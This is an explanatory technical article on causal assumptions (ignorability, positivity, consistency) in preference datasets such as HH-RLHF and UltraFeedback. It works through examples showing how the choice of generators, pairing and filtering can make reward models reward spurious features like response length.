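# Ignorability of response generation and pairing in preference datasets

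## Preference datasets, reward models and the idea of ignorability

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label showing which one somebody preferred. Developers of language models use such datasets to train a reward model, which scores each response and uses the scores to predict which one a person would choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known use of reward models, a language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers in place of a person, and training shifts the language model toward answers that score well.

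Before anyone labels a preference dataset, someone has to choose the prompts, the language models that will answer them, how random the answers should be, and which two answers to compare. Assignment is the process that determines which prompt and which two responses a labeller sees. Ignorability is the condition under which an analyst can leave assignment out of the analysis and still draw correct conclusions from the labels. The condition matters because a reward model learns only from these pairs. If the long answers in a dataset mostly come from the strongest language model, length will predict the label even if no labeller cares about length. A property that predicts the label without being a reason for the preference is a spurious feature.

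### From prompt to label

The preference datasets HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are useful to compare because their pipelines differ at nearly every step, though the language models that wrote their responses are long out of date. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset of that name, in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 judged the responses.

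The HH-RLHF crowdworkers wrote their own prompts in open-ended chats, and each worker judged the two replies to their own messages. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or for help with a piece of work and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, which produced the "harmless" subset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The two subsets therefore differ both in their prompts and in the question workers answered when choosing a reply. The picked reply became part of the conversation, which typically ran to about four comparisons, so every prompt after the first reflects the same worker's earlier choices. Cui and colleagues instead took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT and all the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

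The generator is the language model, together with its settings, that writes a response. The responses in HH-RLHF came mainly from models with 52 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues divide the data by the kind of model that produced them.

| Part of HH-RLHF | Generator | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to act as if it had a helpful-and-harmless prompt in front of it | 44,000 | 42,000 |
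| Rejection sampling | The same model, with an early reward model selecting among its responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models already trained on human feedback, refreshed about weekly | 22,000 | none |

Task and generator are correlated in these counts. About 95% of the red-teaming comparisons come from the base model, compared with 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. If a reward model were trained on all the data, responses from the later, better generators would appear almost only in helpfulness comparisons.

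UltraFeedback has a pool of 17 generators, from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. For each instruction, Cui and colleagues drew four generators at random and added a randomly drawn "principle" to each one's instructions to vary its behaviour further. They deliberately included several sizes of model from the same family, which tend to share a style but differ in ability, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers. They call this an intervention against spurious correlation between style and quality. It is an unusually explicit attempt to prevent the problem by design, but the strongest models in a mixed pool may still share habits.

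Temperature controls how random a language model's writing is. The model draws one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, and temperature sharpens or flattens that distribution. Near zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time, so two answers to the same prompt are nearly identical. At higher settings the answers differ more, so a labeller has more to choose between but also sees more odd answers. Cui and colleagues report the temperature for their tests of finished models (1 in one experiment, 0.7 in another), but not in their description of how they sampled the dataset's responses.

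A pipeline may generate only the two responses that a labeller will see, or generate more and select from them. For the rejection-sampling part of HH-RLHF, the generator produced several candidates, most often 16, and a reward model trained on the base data selected from them. The two responses shown to a labeller could come from one model or two, and late in the project Anthropic often ran several models at once to compare them. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 received all four responses to an instruction in a single prompt and scored them together, which leaves the pairing to whoever later trains on the scores. Four responses make six possible pairs, and Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs in all. One popular way to use such data is best-of-N, which draws N responses to a prompt and takes the one judged best as the chosen (preferred) response and a weaker one as the rejected response.

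Labelling is the last step. HH-RLHF workers rated the strength of each preference, and Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons at the weakest level. This filter makes a pair's presence in the dataset depend on the worker's judgement, though it is not part of assignment because it acts after that judgement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. On 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, it agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time, where ties counted as a third option and chance would give 33%. The humans agreed with each other slightly less often. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 generators, so if every model was equally likely to be drawn, it graded one of its own answers on about a quarter of the instructions.

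### What a reward model learns from the labels

The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of a response. The model assumes that the probability of preferring $y$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

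The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ of a score function $r_\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^w,\,y^l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^w) - r_\theta(x,y^l)\big),$$

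where $y^w$ is the chosen response and $y^l$ the rejected one. A pair adds little to the loss when the chosen response already leads by a wide margin, and a lot when it trails.

Only differences between scores enter these formulas, so only differences can be learned. Adding 100 points to every response to one prompt and nothing to the responses to another leaves the loss unchanged. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, the same holds for any shift that depends on the prompt alone. If a share $p$ of labellers would prefer $y$ to $y'$ as a response to the same prompt, the labels can determine the gap between their scores, which is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The comparisons don't determine whether a good poem written for one prompt deserves a higher score than a good proof written for another.

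The loss contains the prompt, the two responses and the label, but no term for how that pair came to be in the dataset. Standard training therefore treats assignment as ignorable, though this assumption is usually unstated. For some purposes this works well. Bai and colleagues checked whether the difference between two responses' scores correctly predicted how often raters preferred the higher-scored one. They found their helpfulness model very well calibrated on held-out comparisons from the same collection process.

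### Potential outcomes

An older version of this problem comes from medicine. Suppose each of four patients can have either surgery or a drug. Each patient has two potential outcomes, the survival time that would follow surgery and the one that would follow the drug. The effect of choosing surgery over the drug is the difference between them, which nobody can observe because each patient gets only one treatment.

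Imbens and Rubin (2010), in the draft textbook chapter *Causality*, give such a case. Four patients would live six more years on average with surgery and four more years with the drug. A doctor who knows how long each patient would live under either treatment gives each one the better treatment. Two have surgery, two take the drug, and the surgery patients survive one year less on average than the drug patients. Anyone with only the hospital records would conclude that the drug is better, although average survival would be two years longer if everyone had surgery than if everyone took the drug. The records are accurate but misleading because the doctor's choices depended on the potential outcomes, and the records do not show that dependence.

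Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply this framework to preference data. The treatment is the prompt together with the two responses, and the outcome is the label. Each labeller has a potential label $L(x;y,y')$ for every prompt and pair of responses they could have been shown, which is 1 if they would prefer $y$ and 0 if they would prefer $y'$. The dataset contains the potential label for the pair they were shown, and a reward model has to predict the others. $X$, $Y$ and $Y'$ stand for the prompt and responses actually assigned, and $L$ for the recorded label.

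The propensity of a prompt and pair is the probability that a labeller sees it:

$$\pi(x,y,y') = P(X=x,\; Y=y,\; Y'=y').$$

Every step before labeling affects the probability that a given prompt and pair of responses appears in the dataset. If the two responses are drawn independently, this is the probability of the prompt times the probability of each response given the prompt. The prompt source determines the first factor, and the generators and their temperatures determine the other two. The probability no longer factors this way if the two responses are chosen from a larger batch by comparing them.

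Consistency requires that the recorded label be the potential label for the pair shown:

$$L = L(X;Y,Y').$$

In words, people's recorded answer to a pair is the answer they would give to that pair, whatever else is going on. Imbens and Rubin stress that this assumption requires treatments to have no hidden versions, a condition that UltraFeedback may not fully meet. GPT-4 scored four responses side by side, so its verdict on any two may have depended on the other two, and the pair alone may not fully describe what it was judging. Cui and colleagues regard such cross-reference as a benefit because it steadies the scores.

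Ignorability, which many authors call unconfoundedness, requires that assignment be independent of the potential labels, given whatever information $C$ the dataset records about the labeller and the setting:

$$L(x;y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y') \mid C \quad \text{for all } x, y, y'.$$

Ignorability means that, among labellers with the same recorded characteristics, those who saw one pair would have judged any given pair just as those who saw another pair would. A confounder breaks this assumption by influencing both what people see and how they judge it. For example, medical training would be a confounder if doctors asked more technical questions than other users and also preferred more technical answers, and the dataset did not record who was a doctor.

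Kobalczyk and van der Schaar clarify that the condition concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. Suppose one generator writes long, accurate answers and another writes short, wrong ones. If labellers see these at random, ignorability holds. The problem is one of positivity: length and accuracy always occur together, so no analysis of the labels can separate a preference for one from a preference for the other.

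Positivity, or overlap, requires every prompt and pair of interest to have some chance of appearing:

$$0 < P(X=x,\; Y=y,\; Y'=y') < 1 \quad \text{for all } x, y, y'.$$

The requirement can't be met in practice for whole texts, because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore restate it for features. If a handful of properties such as topic, accuracy and length account for people's preferences, it is enough that every combination of those properties can occur. Even this can fail, or nearly fail. Complete answers tend to be long, for example, so answers that are both complete and brief may be very rare. A probability slightly above zero satisfies the formula but doesn't help with a finite dataset, so statisticians often use a stricter condition. In *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning*, Parnas,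 Even and colleagues (2026) require the probability of treatment to stay at least a fixed distance from both 0 and 1.

Bai and colleagues found something close to a positivity failure. They tested their reward models on two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The models gave the erroneous reply a much higher score. Anthropic researchers had written both replies by hand, while the training data held only text from language models, so Bai and colleagues suspect that the polished, misleading reply was unlike anything in that data.

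If consistency, ignorability and positivity all hold, an analyst can infer potential preferences from observed ones. The details of this result depend on what varies in the data.

### Where the word comes from

The term "ignorable" was first used for missing data. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when a statistician may ignore the process that caused some values to go missing, and gave the weakest general conditions under which doing so always leads to correct inferences. Causal questions framed with potential outcomes are also missing-data problems, because the outcome of the treatment not given is a missing value. In *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, Rubin (1978) applied the word to the mechanisms that sample units, assign treatments and record data, calling them ignorable when they are known probabilistic functions of recorded values. In *The central role of the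 propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) defined "strongly ignorable" assignment, which combines independence from the potential outcomes with positivity. They also introduced the propensity score, the probability of receiving a treatment given a person's recorded characteristics.

Random assignment secures ignorability because a coin toss cannot depend on how a patient would have fared. Rosenbaum and Rubin explain that in a properly run trial, the experimenter knows the probability of each treatment, the records include every characteristic that both guided assignment and might affect the outcome, and everyone has a chance of each treatment. Outside experiments, analysts almost never know the probabilities, though they can estimate them from the data. They usually have to assume that the records include every such characteristic. Ding and Li (2017), in their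 review *Causal Inference*, note that no data can directly confirm ignorability outside experiments. This is because ignorability concerns outcomes that nobody observed.

Ding and Li also describe a wider class of ignorable mechanisms, in which assignment may depend on outcomes already observed, as in a trial that chooses the next patient's treatment based on earlier results. Anthropic's weekly retraining is similar, because earlier labels shaped the models that wrote later responses. Under the wider definition, this dependence is not in itself a problem, provided the records include which labels were used to train which model. Letting crowdworkers write their own prompts is a more serious problem, because whatever led a worker to ask a question may also have influenced the verdict, and it is not recorded in the data. This is less of a concern in UltraFeedback, which drew the generating models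 at random and used GPT-4 as the only judge, so different labellers could not choose different prompts. However, it randomized whole models, so accuracy, length and tone were not assigned independently of one another.

Which decisions made before labelling can be ignored depends on how the data will be used. Predicting labels on further pairs from the same pipeline requires only weak assumptions about assignment, because the new pairs will share the pipeline's quirks. Much stronger assumptions are needed to score answers from a language model that did not exist when the labels were collected, or to establish that people prefer longer answers because they are longer. A choice of prompts, generators, temperature or pairing that does not harm prediction may still invalidate an explanation of why people prefer certain answers.

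## When the choice of responses biases what is learned

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove two results about when unrecorded preferences can be inferred from recorded ones, the first for whole texts and the second for features of texts. The difference matters because a dataset can meet the ignorability condition and still make length look like a reason for preferring a response.

### From recorded labels to potential labels

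Proposition 1 covers whole texts. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over labellers. Under consistency, ignorability and positivity,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,\; Y=y,\; Y'=y'].$$

The left side is the share of all labellers who would prefer $y$ if everyone saw this pair. The right side is the share who did prefer it among the labellers who saw the pair. By ignorability, the labellers who saw the pair have the same potential labels, on average, as all labellers, so averaging over only them gives the same result. Positivity ensures that some labellers saw the pair. By consistency, the label each of them gave is their potential label for that pair, so the two sides are equal. If 70% of a large group who saw the pair chose $y$, then about 70% of all labellers would choose it if they saw the pair.

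Proposition 1 has little direct use, because almost no text appears twice. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about $10^{94}$ different 20-token responses. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, often no more than one person scores each pair. For nearly every pair a reward model will have to judge, there are no scores from which to compute the average on the right side of the equation.

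They therefore assume that people react to a limited set of latent features, meaning features the dataset does not list. Some, written $Z^X$, belong to the prompt alone, such as its topic or the type of task. Others, written $Z^T$ for one response and $Z'^T$ for the other, describe the responses. These include length, style and correctness, though judging correctness requires knowing the question.

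Two assumptions then replace positivity for whole texts. Latent sufficiency requires the features to capture everything about the prompt and response that affects the score. Latent positivity is positivity for combinations of these features, across the prompt and both responses. Together with consistency and ignorability, these give Proposition 2:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid Z^X=z^X,\; Z^T=z^T,\; Z'^T=z'^T],$$

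where the lower-case $z$'s are the features of the particular prompt and responses. To predict how people would choose between a brief, correct answer and a long, wrong one to a new history question, an analyst can average the labels on old pairs with the same profile. With two yes-or-no features for the prompt and five for each response, there are 4,096 profiles. If UltraFeedback's 340,025 pairs fell evenly across them, each would have about 83.

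The list has to include the prompt's features, even though both responses answer the same prompt. These features would cancel out if they added the same amount to both scores, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that they rarely do. For instance, people want more concision in a summary than in a short story, so being shorter can help a response on one task and hurt it on another.

Latent sufficiency is the hardest assumption to satisfy here. Nobody has a complete list of what influences people's judgements of text, so a reward model has to learn its own features from the labels. It may miss some that matter or learn others that merely correlate with them.

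### Preferences between texts and effects of features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar remark that ignorability concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. Ignorability therefore survives the choice of generators, temperature and pairing, because none of these changes who the labellers are. Whether developers can ignore these choices still depends on what the analyst wants to learn.

Take preferences between whole texts first. Suppose each label depends only on the visible text plus noise:

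$$L = f(x,y,y',U),$$

where $U$ covers everything else that influences the labeller, such as taste, mood and attention, and has no connection with which pair the labeller sees. A developer can then select pairs by any rule that looks only at the texts and where they came from. Always setting the best generator against the worst changes which pairs people judge, but not how they would judge any particular pair.

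Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, made the general version of this point about classifiers, which predict a label from an input. Let $S=1$ mean that an example enters the dataset. If, for a given input, entry does not depend on the label, then

$$P(L=1 \mid x,y,y',S=1) = P(L=1 \mid x,y,y').$$

In a simulation, she drew 1,000 points from a known logistic curve and kept each point with a probability that rose with its horizontal position. Few points remained on the left, but logistic regression recovered the same curve. She also trained classifiers on a standard set of census records in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to be selected as older people. The harm from this selection shrank for logistic regression as the training set grew, but naive Bayes, which treats input features as independent once the label is known, got worse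 with more data. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, so her argument also applies to reward models, as long as the score function is flexible enough to represent people's actual preferences.

Zadrozny notes that econometricians usually address a harder problem than builders of classifiers, because they want to know how an outcome truly depends on each variable, not just to predict it. Finding out whether people prefer longer answers because of their length is a problem of this harder kind.

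Political scientists face this problem when they use texts as treatments. In a typical experiment, some people read a negative campaign advertisement, others read a different one, and the researcher compares how many in each group go on to vote. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show that randomly assigning the advertisements does not identify the effect of negativity, because making a text more negative requires changing its words, and the new words may differ in other ways too.

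Fong and Grimmer give a numerical example in which negative advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points on average. Advertisements about policy raise turnout, and two-thirds of the non-negative advertisements concern policy, compared with a quarter of the negative ones. A researcher who ignores policy content and compares readers of negative and non-negative advertisements estimates a drop of 10.7 points, even though the advertisements were randomly assigned. This omitted-variable bias disappears if the omitted feature is equally common in texts with and without the measured feature, or if it has no average effect on the outcome. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments from two leading political science journals and judged 66% of them vulnerable to this kind of confounding.

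These researchers attribute the problem to different assumptions, so their papers can seem to disagree. For Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, omitting a relevant feature violates latent sufficiency but not ignorability. Fong and Grimmer also make separate assumptions about who reads which text and about omitted features. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, treat an incomplete description of the rest of the text as a threat to consistency. All three groups accept that randomly assigning texts to labellers addresses differences between labellers but not correlations within the texts.

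The two kinds of question are hard to separate for a reward model. Its developers may only want to predict choices between whole texts, but the model must generalise to texts nobody has judged, so it relies on features of the texts even if the developers aren't interested in those features.

### Two generators and a preference for correct answers

A small invented dataset shows how much the pairing rule can matter. A strong generator gives correct answers 90% of the time and long answers 80% of the time. A weak generator gives correct answers 50% of the time and long answers 30%. Within each generator, length and correctness are independent. Labellers care only about correctness and choose at random, with equal probability, when both answers are correct or both are wrong.

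Suppose first that each pair contains one response from each generator. In 1,000 such pairs, the strong generator's response is longer in 560 ($0.8 \times 0.7$) and shorter in 60 ($0.2 \times 0.3$), so 620 pairs differ in length. The strong generator alone is correct in 45% of pairs ($0.9 \times 0.5$), the weak one alone in 5% ($0.1 \times 0.5$), and the other half are ties. The longer response is therefore the only correct one in $560 \times 0.45 + 60 \times 0.05 = 255$ pairs, and the shorter one in $560 \times 0.05 + 60 \times 0.45 = 55$.

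| Correct response | Pairs that differ in length | Longer wins | Shorter wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the longer | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Only the shorter | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Both or neither | 310 | 155 | 155 |
| Total | 620 | 410 | 210 |

The longer response wins 410 times out of 620, or 66%. A Bradley–Terry model whose only input is length would score longer responses $\log(410/210)$, or about 0.67 points, higher than shorter ones, even though no labeller cares about length.

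If both responses come from the same generator, the longer one wins 50% of the time, because neither generator is more likely to be correct when its response is longer.

Drawing the generator of each response at random does not remove the problem, because a response's length still depends on which generator wrote it. In 2,000 pairs, about 1,000 would contain one response from each generator, 500 would contain two from the strong one and 500 two from the weak one. Among pairs that differ in length, the longer response wins 410 of the 620 mixed pairs, 80 of the 160 strong–strong pairs and 105 of the 210 weak–weak pairs. Altogether it wins 595 out of 990, which is still 60%. In the combined pool, 79% of long responses are correct, against 59% of short ones. UltraFeedback also draws generators at random, so the same problem applies there.

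A model fitted to both correctness and length would put all the weight on correctness and none on length under any of the three designs. The table shows that when the two responses are equally correct, the longer one wins exactly half the time, and when only one is correct, that one wins regardless of length. *Long Story Short* (2021), a paper on omitted-variable bias in machine learning, describes the bias in linear models as the difference between a "short" regression that leaves a variable out and a "long" one that includes it. In the Bradley–Terry version here, the short model gives length 0.67 points and the long model gives it zero.

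Real reward models fall between these extremes. They receive the whole text, so in principle nothing is missing, but a model may miss a wrong digit in a calculation even when it easily detects 300 extra words. Suppose a model classifies each response as correct or incorrect with 80% accuracy and its errors are random. Among the mixed pairs where it gives both responses the same label, the longer response still wins 60% of the time, so this level of accuracy removes less than half of the excess over 50%.

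The labellers are the same in all three designs, so a real taste for length would also have shown up in the same-generator pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several environments may identify preferences under weaker conditions. Still, same-generator pairs give the right answer here only because length and correctness are independent within each generator. If a model tends to write more when its answer is correct, its long responses will beat its short ones because they are correct more often.

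Discarding everything that correlates with length would also be a mistake. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the "non-spurious" latent features of a text can be recovered from data under certain conditions. When an analyst supplies a proxy for the unwanted property, such as response length, the paper defines non-spurious features as those statistically independent of the proxy. Correctness would not meet this definition in the pooled two-generator data, because long responses are correct more often. A reward model trained only on the non-spurious features would therefore lose the one thing the labellers care about.

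What to hold fixed depends partly on the question. Lin and colleagues distinguish a feature's isolated effect, measured when the rest of the text has the same distribution in both groups, from its natural effect, which includes whatever usually accompanies the feature. The 66% win rate reflects the natural association, and the isolated effect is zero. Fong and Grimmer also advise against adjusting for consequences of the feature of interest. A longer answer has room for more detail, so an analyst who holds detail constant is mostly estimating the effect of padding. A developer may want to know that effect, but whether people like fuller answers is a different question.

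### When more data helps

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, distinguish identification (whether the data could reveal the effect under stated assumptions) from estimation (how accurately a finite dataset does so). More data of the same kind improves only estimation. In their example, an automated judge favours long responses and there are no unbiased human labels to check it against, so collecting more judgements gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

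Preference data can have four problems that are easy to confuse: a hidden trait of the labeller, selection of pairs by their labels, an omitted feature, and too little overlap. More pairs from the same pipeline help only with the last, and only if some overlap already exists.

Only a hidden trait violates ignorability in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's sense. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are doctors, and that 80% of doctors but only 30% of other users would prefer the more technical of two responses. If everyone judged the pair, 55% would choose the technical response. If doctors ask most of the technical questions and so make up 90% of those who see the pair, the recorded figure is 75%, and collecting more labels in the same way would not correct it. Recording who is a doctor would fix this, as long as some people in each group see the pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulate this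 kind of confounding with the two subsets of HH-RLHF.

Disagreement between labellers is a separate matter. If doctors and other users saw pairs at random, the 55% would be an accurate average, but it would not show that the two groups disagreed. Reward models can also miss disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that, even after training on every annotator's label, they predicted about as large a gap in score for pairs that divided annotators as for pairs on which annotators largely agreed. This is a reason to model groups separately even when pairs are assigned at random.

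Selecting pairs by their labels breaks the condition in Zadrozny's result, because whether a pair enters the dataset depends on how people judged it. The practice is common. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a dataset of 7,118 pairs whose developers excluded pairs with an average preference near zero, for example when three annotators gave ratings of −1, −1 and 1. Such pairs add noise, so the rule is sensible, but it changes what the remaining labels mean. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response, three of them judge the pair, and the developer keeps it only if they are unanimous. All three choose the more popular response with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$ and the other with probability $0.4^3 = 0.064$. Among the pairs kept, the more popular response wins 77% of the time, which preserves the correct ranking but exactly triples the Bradley–Terry gap.

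The same rule can make a spurious feature more predictive of preference. If a developer removed every tie on correctness from the two-generator data, the longer response would win 255 of the remaining 310 pairs, or 82%, up from 66%.

Filtering with a reward model can also introduce that model's biases into the dataset. In an extreme case, if the reward model always scored longer responses higher, keeping only the labels that matched its scores would leave a dataset in which the longer response always won. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of open preference datasets, supports filtering by reward after finding that a substantial share of recorded preferences in most task categories conflicted with an independent reward model. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) tests subsets containing the 10% of pairs that rank highest on measures based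 partly on the difference in reward between the two responses.

Some evidence suggests that careful filtering improves labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses two reward models together to keep or flip labels. Humans agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones, compared with 69% and 57% when an older reward model did the filtering alone. These figures make it unlikely that the filter simply imposes arbitrary preferences, but its remaining mistakes could still favour one style, since an agreement rate doesn't measure the direction of the errors. Collecting more filtered pairs would not reveal such a bias, but keeping the discarded pairs and the original labels would, because an analyst could then study how the filter worked.

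An omitted feature also survives any increase in the number of pairs. With ten times as many from the same two generators, the longer response would still win 66% of the time, with a smaller margin of error. Lin and colleagues bound the damage as follows:

$$|\text{bias}|^2 \le \sigma^2\,\nu^2\,C_Y^2\,C_D^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error in predicting people's responses from the features the analyst recorded, and $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight needed to balance texts with the feature of interest against texts without it. The analyst has to choose the two $C$ terms, which express how much the omitted features could add to the prediction and to the weights. None of these quantities shrinks just because the dataset grows.

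As Fong and Grimmer point out, text does have one advantage over most observational data, because every possible confounder of this kind is in the text and a researcher who thinks of one can go back and measure it. They tested this in a survey experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, using 555,660 possible texts assembled from interchangeable passages. Passages about a past US commitment to Hong Kong raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. These passages also mentioned dates more often, so the researchers coded all the texts for dates and adjusted for them, which lowered the estimate only to 4.7. Someone could likewise check the answers in an old preference dataset for correctness years after its collection. It helps to have many different texts, as they did, because with one text per condition, as in the usual survey experiment, adding respondents can't separate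 features that always occur together.

However, *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that measuring more features makes ignorability more plausible but overlap harder to achieve. With enough detail about a text, its length becomes nearly predictable from its other features, so few comparable texts of a different length remain. Lin and colleagues find the same tension in choosing how to represent text. A rich numerical summary from a language model predicts people's responses well but can produce extreme weights.

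How much data it takes to make up for weak overlap depends on how closely the features move together. Suppose people care about accuracy and thoroughness, and the differences between two responses on these features follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The pairs that best reveal how people trade one feature off against the other are those in which one response is more accurate and the other more thorough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the probability of such a conflict as

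$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

With no correlation, half of all pairs contain a conflict. At a correlation of 0.9, only 14% do, so a developer needs about three and a half times as many pairs to get the same number of conflicts. They regard this as a statistical problem that unlimited data would solve. They give the same interpretation of the drop in accuracy they saw when test pairs from UltraFeedback broke a correlation present in training. At a correlation of 1, no pair contains a conflict, and positivity fails outright. The developer then has to create responses that the generators would not produce on their own, such as two answers to the same prompt that differ in thoroughness but are equally accurate.

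## What the sampling rule makes a reward model learn

In the two-generator example, the pairing rule determined only which responses labellers saw, and the labellers chose the winner. Many developers combine these steps. They take the chosen response from a strong generator and the rejected one from a weak generator, or they draw several responses from one generator and keep the best and the worst. The selection rule then also sets the label, so its effect on the preferences in the data can't be ignored. For several common rules, learning theory gives an explicit formula for the resulting scores.

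### Preferences as frequencies in a dataset

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data instead of from an assumption about how people choose. Let $P(x,y,y')$ be the probability that an entry in the dataset has prompt $x$, chosen response $y$ and rejected response $y'$. They define the conditional preference distribution as

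$$\omega(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad a = P(x,y,y'), \quad b = P(x,y',y).$$

If two responses to a prompt appear together 100 times and $y$ is chosen 70 times, then $\omega$ is 0.7, whether people or a rule made the choices. When people judge the pairs and ignorability holds, $\omega$ is the share of labellers who would prefer $y$. When a rule sets the labels, $\omega$ is how often the rule chooses $y$ over the other response.

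Pukdee and colleagues then prove that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[D\big(\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big], \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The term $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's probability matches the one in the data and grows as the two differ more. The average counts each pair in proportion to how often the dataset compares it. Training therefore projects the conditional preference distribution onto the Bradley–Terry family by finding the closest member, with common comparisons weighted most heavily. With enough data, the frequencies make no difference if some score function matches every $\omega$ exactly, but otherwise they affect the result.

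Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for responses linked by comparisons: exact scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. Two developers collecting data from people with these same preferences can rank A and C in opposite orders, depending on which pairs they compare. A developer who rarely compares C with A will get scores that rank A first, then B, then C. One who rarely compares A with B will get scores that rank B first, then C, then A.

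The same result can occur without cycles. The length-only reward model in the two-generator example was also a projection, because length alone could not reproduce the labels, so how much it rewarded length changed with the pairing rule. Zadrozny's result on selection does not cover the cyclic example or this one, because in both the score function is not flexible enough to reproduce the labels.

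*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO also projects the true reward onto the rewards the model can represent, weighting each pair by how often it appears. When the model can't represent the true reward, these counts can reverse a preference or leave the trained model with a lower average reward than it started with.

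Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result on synthetic data. They took preferences that fitted the Bradley–Terry model and added small cycles, keeping the frequency of each comparison and the best-fitting scores unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, training recovered those scores about equally well with and without the cycles. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the cycles, compared with 2.8 without them. More data could not remove the part of that error caused by the cycles.

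### Separate generators for good and bad responses

The simplest case is one in which the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. Let $p_+(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the source of chosen responses writes $y$, and $p_-(y \mid x)$ the same for the source of rejected responses. The odds that $y$ is the chosen one when it appears with $y'$ are then

$$\frac{\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)}{\omega(y' \succ y \mid x)} = \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)} \;\Big/\; \frac{p_+(y' \mid x)}{p_-(y' \mid x)}.$$

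Taking logarithms splits the right side into a term for $y$ minus the same term for $y'$, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry form. As Pukdee and colleagues prove, the learned score is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. A response that the first source writes four times as often as the second gets a score of $\log 4$, or about 1.4.

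They point out that a developer can guarantee this form by using a "good" generator for the chosen responses and a "bad" one for the rejected responses. However, the formula gives the log-odds for guessing which generator wrote a text, and it has no term for quality. A reward model that fitted such data perfectly would therefore detect authorship, and its score would reflect every difference between the generators, including differences in style.

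The two generators from the previous section show how large this effect can be. The strong generator's responses are correct 90% of the time and long 80% of the time, while the weak generator's are correct 50% of the time and long 30% of the time. Suppose a developer always records the strong generator's response as chosen, without asking anyone to compare the two.

| Response | Probability from strong generator | Probability from weak generator | Learned score |
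|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 0.72 | 0.15 | 1.57 |
| Wrong and long | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.63 |
| Correct and short | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.66 |
| Wrong and short | 0.02 | 0.35 | −2.86 |

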